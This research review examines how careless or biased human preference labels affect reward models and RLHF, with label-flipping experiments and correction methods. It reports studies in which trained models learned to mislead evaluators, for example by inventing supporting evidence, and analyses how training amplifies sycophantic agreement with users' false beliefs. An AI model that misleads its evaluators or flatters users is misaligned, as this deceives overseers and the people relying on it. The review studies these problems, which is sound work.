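The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers, and the gap was widest for assertive responses. The crowd workers thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers thought they contained fewer. The researchers admit that their judgments were not strictly unbiased, and they knew what they were looking for.

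The pay may help explain why the crowd workers missed so much. Hosking and colleagues paid 60p per pair, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so spent less than 2.8 minutes on each pair. In that time a worker had to read two responses, check both for seven kinds of error and look up any facts on Wikipedia or Google. Being paid by the pair gave workers a reason to save time by judging accuracy from tone.

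More assertive responses also received higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This could be partly because better responses sound more confident, and Hosking and colleagues say they cannot determine the direction of causation.

The models in that experiment are now several generations old, but later work suggests that the problem persists. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how far native speakers of several languages relied on answers worded with different degrees of certainty, and reports overreliance across the languages studied. In English, 96 percent of GPT-4o's answers contained expressions of moderate or strong certainty. The study supports the earlier finding only indirectly, because relying on one answer is a different task from choosing between two.

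### Three minutes for a long story

Time limits can prevent people from checking even when they want to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people from the freelance site Upwork to judge a model's answers to questions about a long passage, and ten engineering and computer science students to judge model-written programs. Both groups judged outputs from before and after the models were trained with a reward that stood in for human approval.

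The table gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Time limit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of similar answers | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

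The models had barely improved at the tasks themselves. Wen and colleagues concluded that training had made wrong outputs more convincing, for example by leading the models to invent supporting evidence.

Later work has cast doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model did not see the passage, so training under these conditions could make the model's answers more convincing but not more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human evaluations.

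Their criticism concerns how the models came to mislead people and doesn't affect the evidence that people judge long material badly in three minutes. Even before the disputed training, evaluators gave the wrong verdict on 41 to 43 percent of the answers, when guessing would give 50 percent. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which takes around 15 minutes to read. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, but no bonus could give them enough time to read a passage of that length in full.

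Wen and colleagues argue that their evaluators did not simply try less hard with the trained models. On programs, evaluators spent slightly longer after the models were trained (558 seconds compared with 540) and still made more mistakes. On questions, they used the full three minutes both before and after the models were trained, so time spent could not have shown any extra effort.

These experiments don't measure how much a tighter deadline damages preference labels. Wen and colleagues set one time limit for each task, Chang and colleagues set a minimum of 90 seconds, and none of the studies compared annotators who had different amounts of time for the same pairs. The workers who described impossible deadlines to journalists and unions may well be right about the effect on quality.

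### Getting tired

The effect of fatigue is also hard to assess from these studies because the sessions were short. Participants each judged 10 pairs in De Langis and colleagues' study and 20 in Wu's, while an annotator on a paid project may judge hundreds in a week.

The closest evidence comes from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), in which three annotators labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The researchers counted how many times in a row each person gave the same label. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh, which means the chance that a label repeated the one before it rose from about 31 percent to about 44 percent. For two of the three annotators, runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch onwards, and agreement between annotators fell most steeply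 in the same batches.

The researchers call this autopilot, but three people are too few to show how common it is. Longer runs could also occur if later batches happened to contain more texts with the same sentiment.

A vendor could apply the same measure to preference labels if its software randomly placed the two responses on the left or right. An attentive annotator would then choose each side about half the time, and her runs of same-side choices would average about two. Much longer runs would expose someone who had started always clicking on the left. But the measure would miss someone who always chose the longer response, as would reversing the order of repeated pairs.

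## Audits of finished preference datasets

Unlike an experiment on annotators, an audit doesn't require their cooperation. Anyone with a copy of the dataset can do one, even years after the annotators have left the project. Audits sometimes uncover serious faults. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset rated by GPT-4. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Someone found the bug months after the release by inspecting the data by hand.

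A careless annotator is harder to find by auditing the finished dataset, because a label chosen at random looks the same as an honest minority opinion.

### How often people agree

Auditors usually start by counting how often two people choose the same response. For Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, published in 2022, Wu reports that the company's researchers and annotators agreed 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin flips. Participants in Wu's swapping experiment matched the recorded labels in 56.1 percent of 1,000 choices. Chance could move that figure by about three points either way, which is not enough to explain the gap from 63 percent. The choice of pairs might explain it, since Wu used only responses of 50 to 500 characters, and two short replies to the same prompt may differ less than two long ones.

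Agreement is higher in some other datasets. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites earlier reports of 76 percent agreement for summaries and 73 percent for responses to general instructions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual annotators' labels for two datasets that had been public only with combined labels. They counted the pairs on which annotators preferred opposite responses, excluding those on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

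| Dataset | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | Researcher and annotator choose the same response | 63% |
| The same data, relabelled in 2026 | New participant chooses the recorded response | 56.1% |
| Summaries | People agree with the recorded preference | 76% |
| General instructions | Two annotators choose the same response | 73% |
| MultiPref | Four annotators take opposite sides | 39% |
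| HelpSteer2 | Three to five annotators take opposite sides | 24% |

The 39 percent for MultiPref looks worse than it is, because four annotators have more chances to disagree than two. Suppose all pairs are equally clear and each annotator picks the popular response 88 percent of the time. Any two annotators then agree on 79 percent of pairs, but all four agree on only 60 percent. Leaving out slight preferences, however, makes the data look better. On weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, MultiPref scores only 0.27 and HelpSteer2 0.39.

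Some datasets have had disagreements removed before an auditor sees them. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs on which annotators disagreed most, and Zhang and colleagues had to put them back. An agreement rate calculated from such a release is too high.

### The claim that a fifth or more of labels are wrong

Papers on preference training often state that 20 to 40 percent of labels are noisy. *PORT* (2026), for example, reports that 20 to 40 percent of annotations in commonly used datasets contain "labeling errors". It takes the figure from *ROPO*, by Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), which uses the weaker term "noise". Liang and colleagues count ambiguous preferences as noise, as well as incorrect ones, and they apply the figure to both human and AI annotators.

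*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) lists noise rates from earlier work. Only one of the ten rows concerns human labels, and it gives a rate of 19 to 37 percent for MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. The other nine concern AI judges and reward models. A reward model's noise rate is normally the share of human labels it fails to predict. That calculation treats the human labels as correct, so it can't show how many of them are wrong.

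Liu and colleagues state in *How Humans Help LLMs* that noise exceeds 20 percent in many datasets, citing four papers. Gao and colleagues list all four as sources for reward models.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites two other papers for a noise rate of more than 25 percent in Anthropic's dataset. It distinguishes mathematically between two kinds of noise: mislabelled data, in which someone has recorded the wrong response as the better one, and uncertain data, in which the comparison is so ambiguous that the label is close to a guess.

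Liang and colleagues recommend discarding the 20 percent of pairs that the model fits worst, partly because they believe that 20 to 30 percent of preference data is noise. If much of that noise is minority taste, a developer following this advice discards opinions it paid to collect. The human figures support the more modest claim that people often disagree about which response is better.

### One agreement rate, many explanations

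Low agreement alone does not show that annotators were careless, because unclear pairs and differences in taste also lower it. The expert-check formula gives the agreement rate as (1 + cη)/2, where η measures the annotators' care and c reflects how clear the pairs are and how far the researchers share the annotators' tastes. An agreement rate of 0.63 implies cη = 0.26, which many combinations of c and η would produce. The last column of the table assumes that all pairs are equally clear and that the researchers have the same tastes as the annotators.

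| Commitment rate η | c | How careful people would split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 75–25 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 79–21 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 86–14 |
| 0.26 | 1 | 100–0 |

Anthropic's annotators may have read everything and faced pairs that were fairly close in quality, or they may have chosen at random on half the pairs and faced pairs with much clearer differences in quality.

The same problem affects agreement between two annotators, except that both may be careless. If both have commitment rate η, they agree on a fraction (1 + cη²)/2 of pairs. The 73 percent agreement for general instructions could come from annotators who are always careful, with c = 0.46, or from annotators who are careful on four pairs in five, with c = 0.72.

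A third set of labels helps only if the pairs and tastes stay the same. Wu's figure of 56.1 percent corresponds to a product of about 0.12. Dividing that by 0.26 would give the new participants a commitment rate of 0.47, assuming that the researchers were fully careful, that everyone shared the same tastes, and that Wu's short responses were as easy to tell apart as the ones the researchers judged. If the short responses were closer in quality, 0.47 understates how careful the participants were.

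*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* provides some support for the idea that the pairs were close, reporting that Anthropic's dataset contains many more pairs of similar responses. But it also suggests that the labels may be noisier to begin with, because reward models trained on them make less certain predictions. Close pairs and careless labels both make a reward model less certain, so we can't tell from this observation which is responsible.

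Very clear pairs could show how much care people took. If every attentive person would choose the same response, agreement depends only on care. With dozens of labels per pair, an auditor could recognise such pairs because nearly everyone agrees on them. If 98 percent of the labels on one pair match, at most about 4 percent were coin flips, since about half of coin flips would match the majority. But MultiPref has only four labels per pair and HelpSteer2 three to five, which is too few to identify clear pairs this way. People may also take more care over an obvious pair, which needs little reading, than over two long answers.

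### Labels from people without an opinion

Low agreement can also come from attentive annotators who have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues base this argument on decades of survey research. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost random answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues place labels on a spectrum from non-attitudes through constructed preferences to genuine preferences. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but gives one because the task requires it. A person forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever strikes her first, so it may change with the wording. A genuine preference reflects what the person really values or likes, though it may not be fully settled. Careless ratings, such as those from people who did not read the response, fall into a separate category,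 the measurement artefact, which also includes ratings from people who misunderstood the scale.

The diagnostics test whether a labeller answers consistently when the question is effectively the same. An auditor can compare the labeller's ratings of the same item on different occasions, the same request in different words, the same pair in reverse order, or different items that involve the same value. A labeller who understands "helpful" in an unusual way but applies that understanding consistently would pass all four tests.

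Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. The researchers chose these two because more widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice.

An audit of PRISM found 44 cases in which an annotator gave identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the same friendly response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The audit classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the four artefacts, the chatbot had repeated the user's question, and the annotator scored the reply 47 one time and 1 the other.

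This classification depends mostly on what the annotator was rating. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. But an annotator who moved the slider without reading would produce the same scores. Annotators have little reason to concentrate on a greeting, so lack of opinion and lack of effort probably often occur together.

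The 44 cases also can't show how common each type is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings. In their main analysis, they report inconsistency in 20 percent of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM, but in an appendix they report it in 55 percent of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold.

The PluriHarms results are better evidence against random carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they judged to differ only in wording. For a pair about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24 percent of people rated the two versions more than 30 points apart. Only 5 percent did so for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

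Random ratings should cause large gaps on every topic. Someone who places the slider at random both times will give ratings more than 30 points apart about half the time. Five of 100 people had large gaps on the Goldman Sachs pair, so about ten were probably rating at random. They would account for only about five of the 24 percentage points on the reactor pair, so most of the inconsistency there has some other cause.

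The difference in ratings may be due to the wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe. But the two reactor requests may not be fully equivalent, since one openly mentions ignoring alarms and the other starts with maximising power output. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Labellers who only skimmed for alarming words would also have rated the versions differently, so the result is evidence against random labelling but not against that kind of shortcut.

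### Whom does filtering remove?

In a simulation by Ghafouri and colleagues, dropping inconsistent annotators changed 18.6 percent of harm verdicts. They split the PluriHarms annotators at the median level of inconsistency, then simulated panels of five people voting on whether each request was harmful. An appendix reports that, compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 verdicts changed with only the consistent half and 11 with only the inconsistent half.

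Their abstract also overstates the shift in average ratings. It gives a figure of 13 points, but according to the appendix, this is the difference between the two groups' averages. Removing one of two equal groups would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

More consistent annotators tended to rate content as more harmful (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65), so filtering out inconsistent annotators raises the dataset's average harm rating. The remaining labels may also reflect more careful work, but that depends on how the researchers measured inconsistency.

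For this part, they measured each person's consistency without using repeated ratings. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided that by the variation expected from grouping that person's ratings at random. A ratio well below 1 counts as consistent, and a ratio near 1 as inconsistent.

Suppose two annotators each rate five requests about violence and five about privacy. The first objects only to the worst request in each theme, rating it 90 and the others 10, so her ratio is slightly above 1. The second rates the violence requests 80 to 100 and the privacy requests 30 to 50, so her ratio is below 0.1. The filter would remove the first annotator, although she may have read every request carefully and be more lenient. It would keep the second even if she had looked only at the topic.

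Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that inattention explains their findings. They reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and depends on wording and content. Random clicking is therefore unlikely to explain all of it. But passing an occasional check doesn't show that someone read everything else, and a reader who reacts only to the topic may pass easily.

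Ghafouri and colleagues also found that age, education, politics and religion hardly predicted who was inconsistent. Filtering out inconsistent people therefore does not seem to target any of these groups. But it removes more of the people who see less harm, so it favours one side of the question the dataset is meant to settle. A developer that used the filter would get stricter labels without knowing whether they were more careful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

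### Ambiguous tasks and differences of taste

Zhang and colleagues reach a more favourable view of annotators. They read pairs on which people had disagreed and recorded possible causes, often more than one per pair. To test their categories, three of the researchers independently coded 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
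| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between annotators comes from individual taste rather than mistakes. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Another user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One response described itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt. Careful people could reasonably disagree about which response is better in both pairs.

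However, the researchers could not have found much carelessness with this method, because none of their categories describes a careless annotator. "Errors" refers to mistakes in the responses rather than mistakes by annotators. If half the annotators had flipped coins, the researchers would still have found a difference in length or formatting in many of the pairs. To test whether these differences explain the disagreement, they would also need to code pairs on which annotators agreed. If length differed just as often in those pairs, it would explain little of the disagreement.

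In 11 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2's, at least two annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. Similar quality does not explain these cases, because careful annotators who find two responses nearly equal should report a slight preference at most. Real differences in taste could explain them, but so could an annotator clicking "significantly better" at random.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotator. It also separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. Careless annotators add random variation if they choose by coin flip, but systematic variation if they always choose the longer response. A model designed to represent different points of view would learn the length rule as if it were one of those views.

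Treating disagreement as signal and treating it as error therefore both have drawbacks. Majority voting hides minority tastes. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, even when trained on every label instead of the majority vote. They propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, to reflect how much people differ. But if annotators chose some labels at random, the range will also widen for pairs that no careful person disputes.

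Records that link each label to its annotator would help to separate differences in taste from random labelling. An annotator who likes brief answers will disagree with the majority mainly when the majority prefers a long response, while one who labels at random will disagree on all kinds of pairs, including the obvious ones.

### Length, formatting and flattery

Audits can also look for features that predict which response people chose. Wu trained a reward model on Anthropic's original labels and found that it gave longer responses somewhat higher scores. The correlation was 0.16, so length accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in scores. The correlation grew stronger when Wu corrupted some of the labels before training.

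An average preference can hide opposite tastes. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier research found an overall preference for long responses, but they found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. Annotators also disagreed about formatting, with some preferring headings and lists and others preferring paragraphs.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Haste could cause this, since checking a claim takes longer than agreeing with it. But in a project like Anthropic's, the annotator is also the user who talks to the model, so she may read both replies carefully and still choose the one that agrees with her because she thinks it is right.

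The cause of a length preference is hard to establish from the labels alone. Suppose the longer response wins 60 percent of the labels in a dataset. Every annotator may read carefully and like detail, and so pick the longer response 60 percent of the time. Or four in five annotators may have no preference about length, while one in five always picks the longer response without reading. If the dataset identifies the annotators, an auditor can recognise the second case because a fifth of them will have chosen the longer response every time.

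If every annotator chooses the longer response 60 percent of the time, they may all be careful readers who like detail. They may also each read four pairs in five, with no preference for length, and pick the longer response in the fifth without reading either. A record of how long each choice took might help distinguish these explanations if the longer response won more often among the quick labels. Even that would not prove haste, because people also decide quickly when one response is plainly better, and the better response may often be the longer one. To test for haste, a developer would have to vary the time limit at random, or pad some responses with empty words and see whether annotators start to prefer them.

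## Training experiments with wrong labels

Auditors can seldom tell which kind of carelessness produced a label, but the kind largely determines what a model learns from it. To study this effect directly, researchers add a known amount of error to a dataset and train models on it.

### Weakened preferences and reversed ones

Suppose 70 percent of careful people prefer the shorter of two responses, and annotators label 60 percent of items carefully. If they label the other items at random, the shorter response receives 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.62 of the labels. The labels still favour the shorter response, but the Bradley-Terry score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.49.

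If the annotators instead pick the longer response whenever they are careless, the shorter one gets labels only from careful work, a share of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The score gap becomes −0.32, so the reward model learns to prefer the worse response. This happens whenever ηp is below one half, which for this pair means a commitment rate η below 0.71. Closer pairs reverse with fewer shortcuts. If careful people split 90 to 10, η would have to fall below 0.56, but if they split 55 to 45, one shortcut in ten is enough.

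If the longer response is the better one, the same shortcut inflates its share of the labels from 70 to 82 percent. The reward model still ranks that pair correctly, so a test of its accuracy on such pairs would not reveal the shortcut.

Collecting more labels helps only if the careless labels are random. In that case, a majority vote of 100 labels on the first pair picks the better response about 99 times in 100. If the careless labels are based on length, the vote picks the worse response about 94 times in 100, and almost every time with 1,000 labels. Developers often buy only one label per pair, but a reward model averages over pairs with similar features, so the result is much the same.

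### Flipping labels on purpose

Most experiments add errors by flipping labels, which swaps the preferred and rejected responses in the record. Flipping a label does more damage than choosing it at random, because a random choice matches the careful one half the time. Flipping a share r of the labels therefore has the same effect as labelling a share 2r of the items at random.

Wu flipped between 0 and 50 percent of the 160,800 training labels in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. He then trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels. His main measure was the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected response. Flipping 16.3 percent of the labels halved the margin in the smaller model, and flipping 32.6 percent halved it in the larger one. Random labelling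 flips about half the labels it touches, so these rates correspond to labelling about a third and about two thirds of the items at random. The models differ in design as well as size, so the experiment can't show that larger models tolerate more error.

Random labelling can shrink a reward model's score gaps without changing its ranking. If careful people split 95 to 5 on a pair, labelling a third of the items at random would change the recorded split to 80 to 20, and a perfectly fitted reward model's score gap would fall by about half. The ranking would stay the same, and the developer could compensate for the smaller scores by giving them more weight in later training.

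Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks as the labels do, fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10 percent of the training labels were flipped and by 4.5 points at 30 percent, then dropped to chance at 50 percent. At 10 percent, the reward model ranked 11.3 percent of the pairs differently from the model trained on unflipped labels. Accuracy changed little because about 6 percent of the pairs went from right to wrong and about 5 percent from wrong to right. Two models trained on identical labels might also disagree on some pairs, so the flips may not account for all of these changes.

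Measured accuracy also understates the damage if the test labels contain errors. If one test label in eight is wrong, a real fall of 6 points is measured as 4.5 points.

Flipping labels made the scores depend more on length, raising the correlation from 0.16 to 0.22 at 10 percent flips and 0.29 at 30 percent, possibly because length is easier to learn from noisy labels than subtler signs of quality. At 50 percent flips, the ordinary correlation was back at 0.15, but the rank correlation between length and score reached 0.39. Labels flipped that often contain no information about length, so this dependence must come from the model or the training procedure, not the annotators.

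Wu also tested errors concentrated on particular pairs. Flipping the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the 30 percent with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The first result is alarming because annotators probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but Wu flipped every one of these pairs, so the test shows the effect of errors that all run against the recorded preference. Such errors are closer to a harmful shortcut than to inattention. A person who labels at random would flip only half of the pairs, and if careful people split 55 to 45 on a pair, even completely random labelling changes the recorded split by only five points.

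### Choosing the best of 64 responses

To test whether damaged scores lead to worse choices, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and the reward model trained on unflipped labels then scored that selection. When no labels were flipped, selection improved this score by 0.335 on average. The improvement shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50 percent.

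The top score from every reward model nevertheless rose as the number of candidates grew, even for the model trained with 50 percent of its labels flipped. This would happen even if the scores were unrelated to quality, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of eight. A developer that watches only its reward model's scores will therefore see apparent progress even when the responses have not improved.

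The judge in this test came from the same dataset, so it shares whatever faults the original labels have, such as a preference for longer responses. No person compared the chosen responses. Wu also acknowledges that selecting among finished responses is a milder use of a reward model than training on its scores.

### Why some studies find models tolerant of errors

Gao and colleagues had a large reward model label pairs of summaries and chat replies. They treated its labels as correct and then corrupted some, so they knew exactly which were wrong. They used the resulting labels for direct preference training of a language model with 770 million parameters, then counted how often the reward model scored the trained model's output above the output of the same model before this training.

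When less than 30 percent of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time when 45 percent of the labels were wrong, which is the error rate expected from labelling nine in ten items at random.

Averaging should produce this pattern of small losses followed by a collapse. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, calculate that a method that corrects for flips at rate r needs roughly 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many labels as ordinary training on clean ones. Under random labelling, 1 − 2r equals the commitment rate η, so this multiple is 1/η². The table shows it beside the loss of accuracy in Wu's experiment.

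| Labels flipped | Equivalent share of items labelled at random | Labels needed, compared with clean data | Fall in Wu's accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1.6 times | 0.9 |
| 20% | 40% | 2.8 times | 2.5 |
| 30% | 60% | 6.3 times | 4.5 |
| 40% | 80% | 25 times | not tested |
| 45% | 90% | 100 times | not tested |
| 50% | 100% | no number is enough | 17.4 |

A developer with far more labels than it needs can have half of them replaced with random ones and hardly notice, but a developer with barely enough will notice when a much smaller share is random.

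*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2. The model scored 0.804 on a standard test when a quarter of the labels were random, 0.757 when half were, and 0.532, close to guessing, when all were. A random label is wrong about half the time, so making half the labels random is equivalent to flipping roughly 25 percent of them. The 0.757 score therefore does not conflict with Wu's finding that performance collapses when 50 percent of labels are flipped.

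In *PaTaRM* (2025), an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model got steadily worse with 10 and 20 percent of labels flipped and fell to chance at 50 percent. The paper's own method, which has the model write criteria before it scores, did better with 10 to 20 percent flipped than with clean labels. At 50 percent, the labels carry no information about which response is better, but the method kept some ability to rank responses. The paper attributes this to what the model had learned before this training.

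Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, flipped 20 percent of the labels at random and trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with SimPO, a form of direct preference training. The model's win rate on an automated test that corrects for length rose from 17.1 percent before this training to 25.1 percent after it, compared with 32.1 percent after training on unflipped labels. The seven-point loss is in line with the small losses that Gao and colleagues found at low error rates, but it is almost half of the 15-point gain from training on unflipped labels.

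Some of what these studies count as error is ordinary disagreement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 artificial labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6 percent of them went against the response with the higher true score. The trend the researchers had found with noiseless labels persisted, though less cleanly, and they suspect that more samples are needed to average out the noise. Careful people who split 66 to 34 on a typical pair would produce about the same share of "wrong" labels. Because the formula already accounts for such disagreement, the result is weak evidence that training can tolerate careless labelling.

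Gao and colleagues also conclude that only the amount of error matters, not the type. They compared labels flipped at the same rate on every pair, labels flipped more often on close pairs, and labels chosen from scores with random noise added. None of these errors favours a recognisable feature such as length, so the conclusion doesn't extend to shortcut labelling.

### Errors that follow length

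Cho and colleagues tested the kind of error that Gao and colleagues left out. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset, using several methods. In one version they flipped labels at random, and in the other they flipped them based on response length so that the data favoured shorter responses. Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain direct preference optimisation once the length-based flips reached 20 percent.

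This result comes from one small model and one dataset. The shortcut also favoured shorter responses, whereas developers worry most about shortcuts that favour longer ones. The original labels mildly favour longer responses, so this shortcut worked against the existing pattern. Errors that favour longer responses would reinforce it, and might reduce accuracy less on a test whose labels share the same preference.

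### Correcting for errors during training

If a developer knows how often labels are wrong, it can adjust the training instead of finding the culprits. Training minimises a loss L, a number that is larger the worse the model's prediction fits a label. For a known flip rate ε, Chowdhury and colleagues replace it with

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label as recorded}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

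If one label in five is flipped, and the model's loss on a pair is 0.2 for the right label and 1.7 for the wrong one, the corrected loss is −0.3 for a correctly recorded label and 2.2 for a flipped one. The average over four correct labels and one flipped label is 0.2, the same as with clean data. The correction can't identify which labels are flipped, but the errors cancel over many labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on a simple task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 training pairs with 40 percent of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. With the flipped labels, ordinary direct preference optimisation scored 0.88 and the corrected version scored 0.99, the same as the ordinary method with clean labels. With a separate reward model, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. This was a favourable case, because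 the researchers had removed pairs whose two reviews were close in sentiment. They also tested the method on Anthropic's dialogues, whose true error rate is unknown, and assumed a rate of 10 percent. The corrected method raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model by 51 percent over its starting point, compared with 46 percent for the ordinary method.

The correction depends on the assumed pattern of errors. Applied to the earlier example, it takes an observed share q of the labels and estimates the true preference as

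$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With random labelling on 40 percent of the items, ε is 0.2, and the correction turns the observed share of 0.62 into the true share, 0.70. If the developer overestimates ε as 0.3, it gets 0.80, which greatly overstates the preference. If the careless annotators instead choose the longer response, the observed share is 0.42, and correcting with ε = 0.2 lowers it to 0.37, even further from 0.70. A developer that knew both the shortcut and how often annotators used it could divide 0.42 by 0.6 to get 0.70, but those are the facts it is trying to find out.

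Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by testing different values on held-out labels. Those labels normally come from the same annotators who labelled the training data. If the annotators choose responses by length, a model that has learned to do the same will predict the held-out labels well.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) takes up an approach that doesn't need the error rate. It uses a loss for which the values for a label and for its reverse always add up to the same constant K. With a flip rate ε, the average loss on noisy labels is then

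$$(1-2\varepsilon)L + \varepsilon K$$

where L is the loss on the correct label. Whatever makes L smallest also makes this smallest, as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. The protection still requires errors to be equally likely in both directions, which a length rule is not. One of the paper's tests used pictures of handwritten digits, with the higher digit as the preferred one and 10 to 40 percent random flips.

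Other methods try to give suspicious pairs less influence. Cho and colleagues reduce the weight of pairs whose ranking becomes much less secure after a small change to the model. In a test with 20 percent random flips, 30.1 percent of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of the pairs were flipped, compared with 16.9 percent in the highest-weighted fifth. The method therefore finds some of the errors, but about 70 percent of the lowest-weighted labels were correct. It was more robust than competing methods to both random and length-based flips.

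Discarding pairs works only if the errors are concentrated in the pairs discarded. Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs that were clear by their standard of truth, which removed more than half the data. This helped when most errors were on close pairs, but not when labels were flipped at random, because random flips are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. A developer would also have to judge clarity with an ordinary reward model, trained on the same labels being cleaned.

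### How training enlarges a shared bias

Training on the reward model's scores can turn a mild bias into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for flattery, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. The developer wants high scores without letting the model drift too far from its starting point. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each response y to prompt x is

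$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where r is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the optimisation.

Suppose that 60 percent of the time, annotators prefer a response that agrees with the user's mistake to one that corrects it. The agreeing response then scores higher by 0.41, the natural logarithm of 1.5 (60/40). If the responses otherwise score equally, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. A model that agreed with false beliefs 20 percent of the time before training would do so 27 percent of the time at β = 1, 66 percent at β = 5 and 94 percent at β = 10. Even a slight preference for flattery can have this effect if most annotators share it. Training would amplify a rule of choosing the longer response in the same way.

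Random labelling shrinks the score gaps, which a developer can offset by increasing β. But a larger β also strengthens any shared bias. If some annotators label at random and others always choose the longer response, optimising harder to offset the random labels will also amplify the preference for longer responses.

Shapira and colleagues show that the bias enters through labels on mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. Under weak optimisation, the result depends on the average score gap across these pairs, not on how often the agreeing response wins. For example, an agreeing response might win 55 percent of the labels against each of nine corrections but only 10 percent against a tenth. The one large loss outweighs the nine small wins, so the scores favour correction on average.

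In this example, random labelling can also reverse the overall preference, not just weaken it. If annotators label 40 percent of the items at random, the win rate in the nine narrow wins falls to 53 percent, while the win rate in the heavy defeat rises to 26 percent. Random labels reduce large score gaps proportionally more than small ones, so the average now favours agreement very slightly. The model as a whole can therefore shift in the wrong direction even though each comparison still favours the right response.

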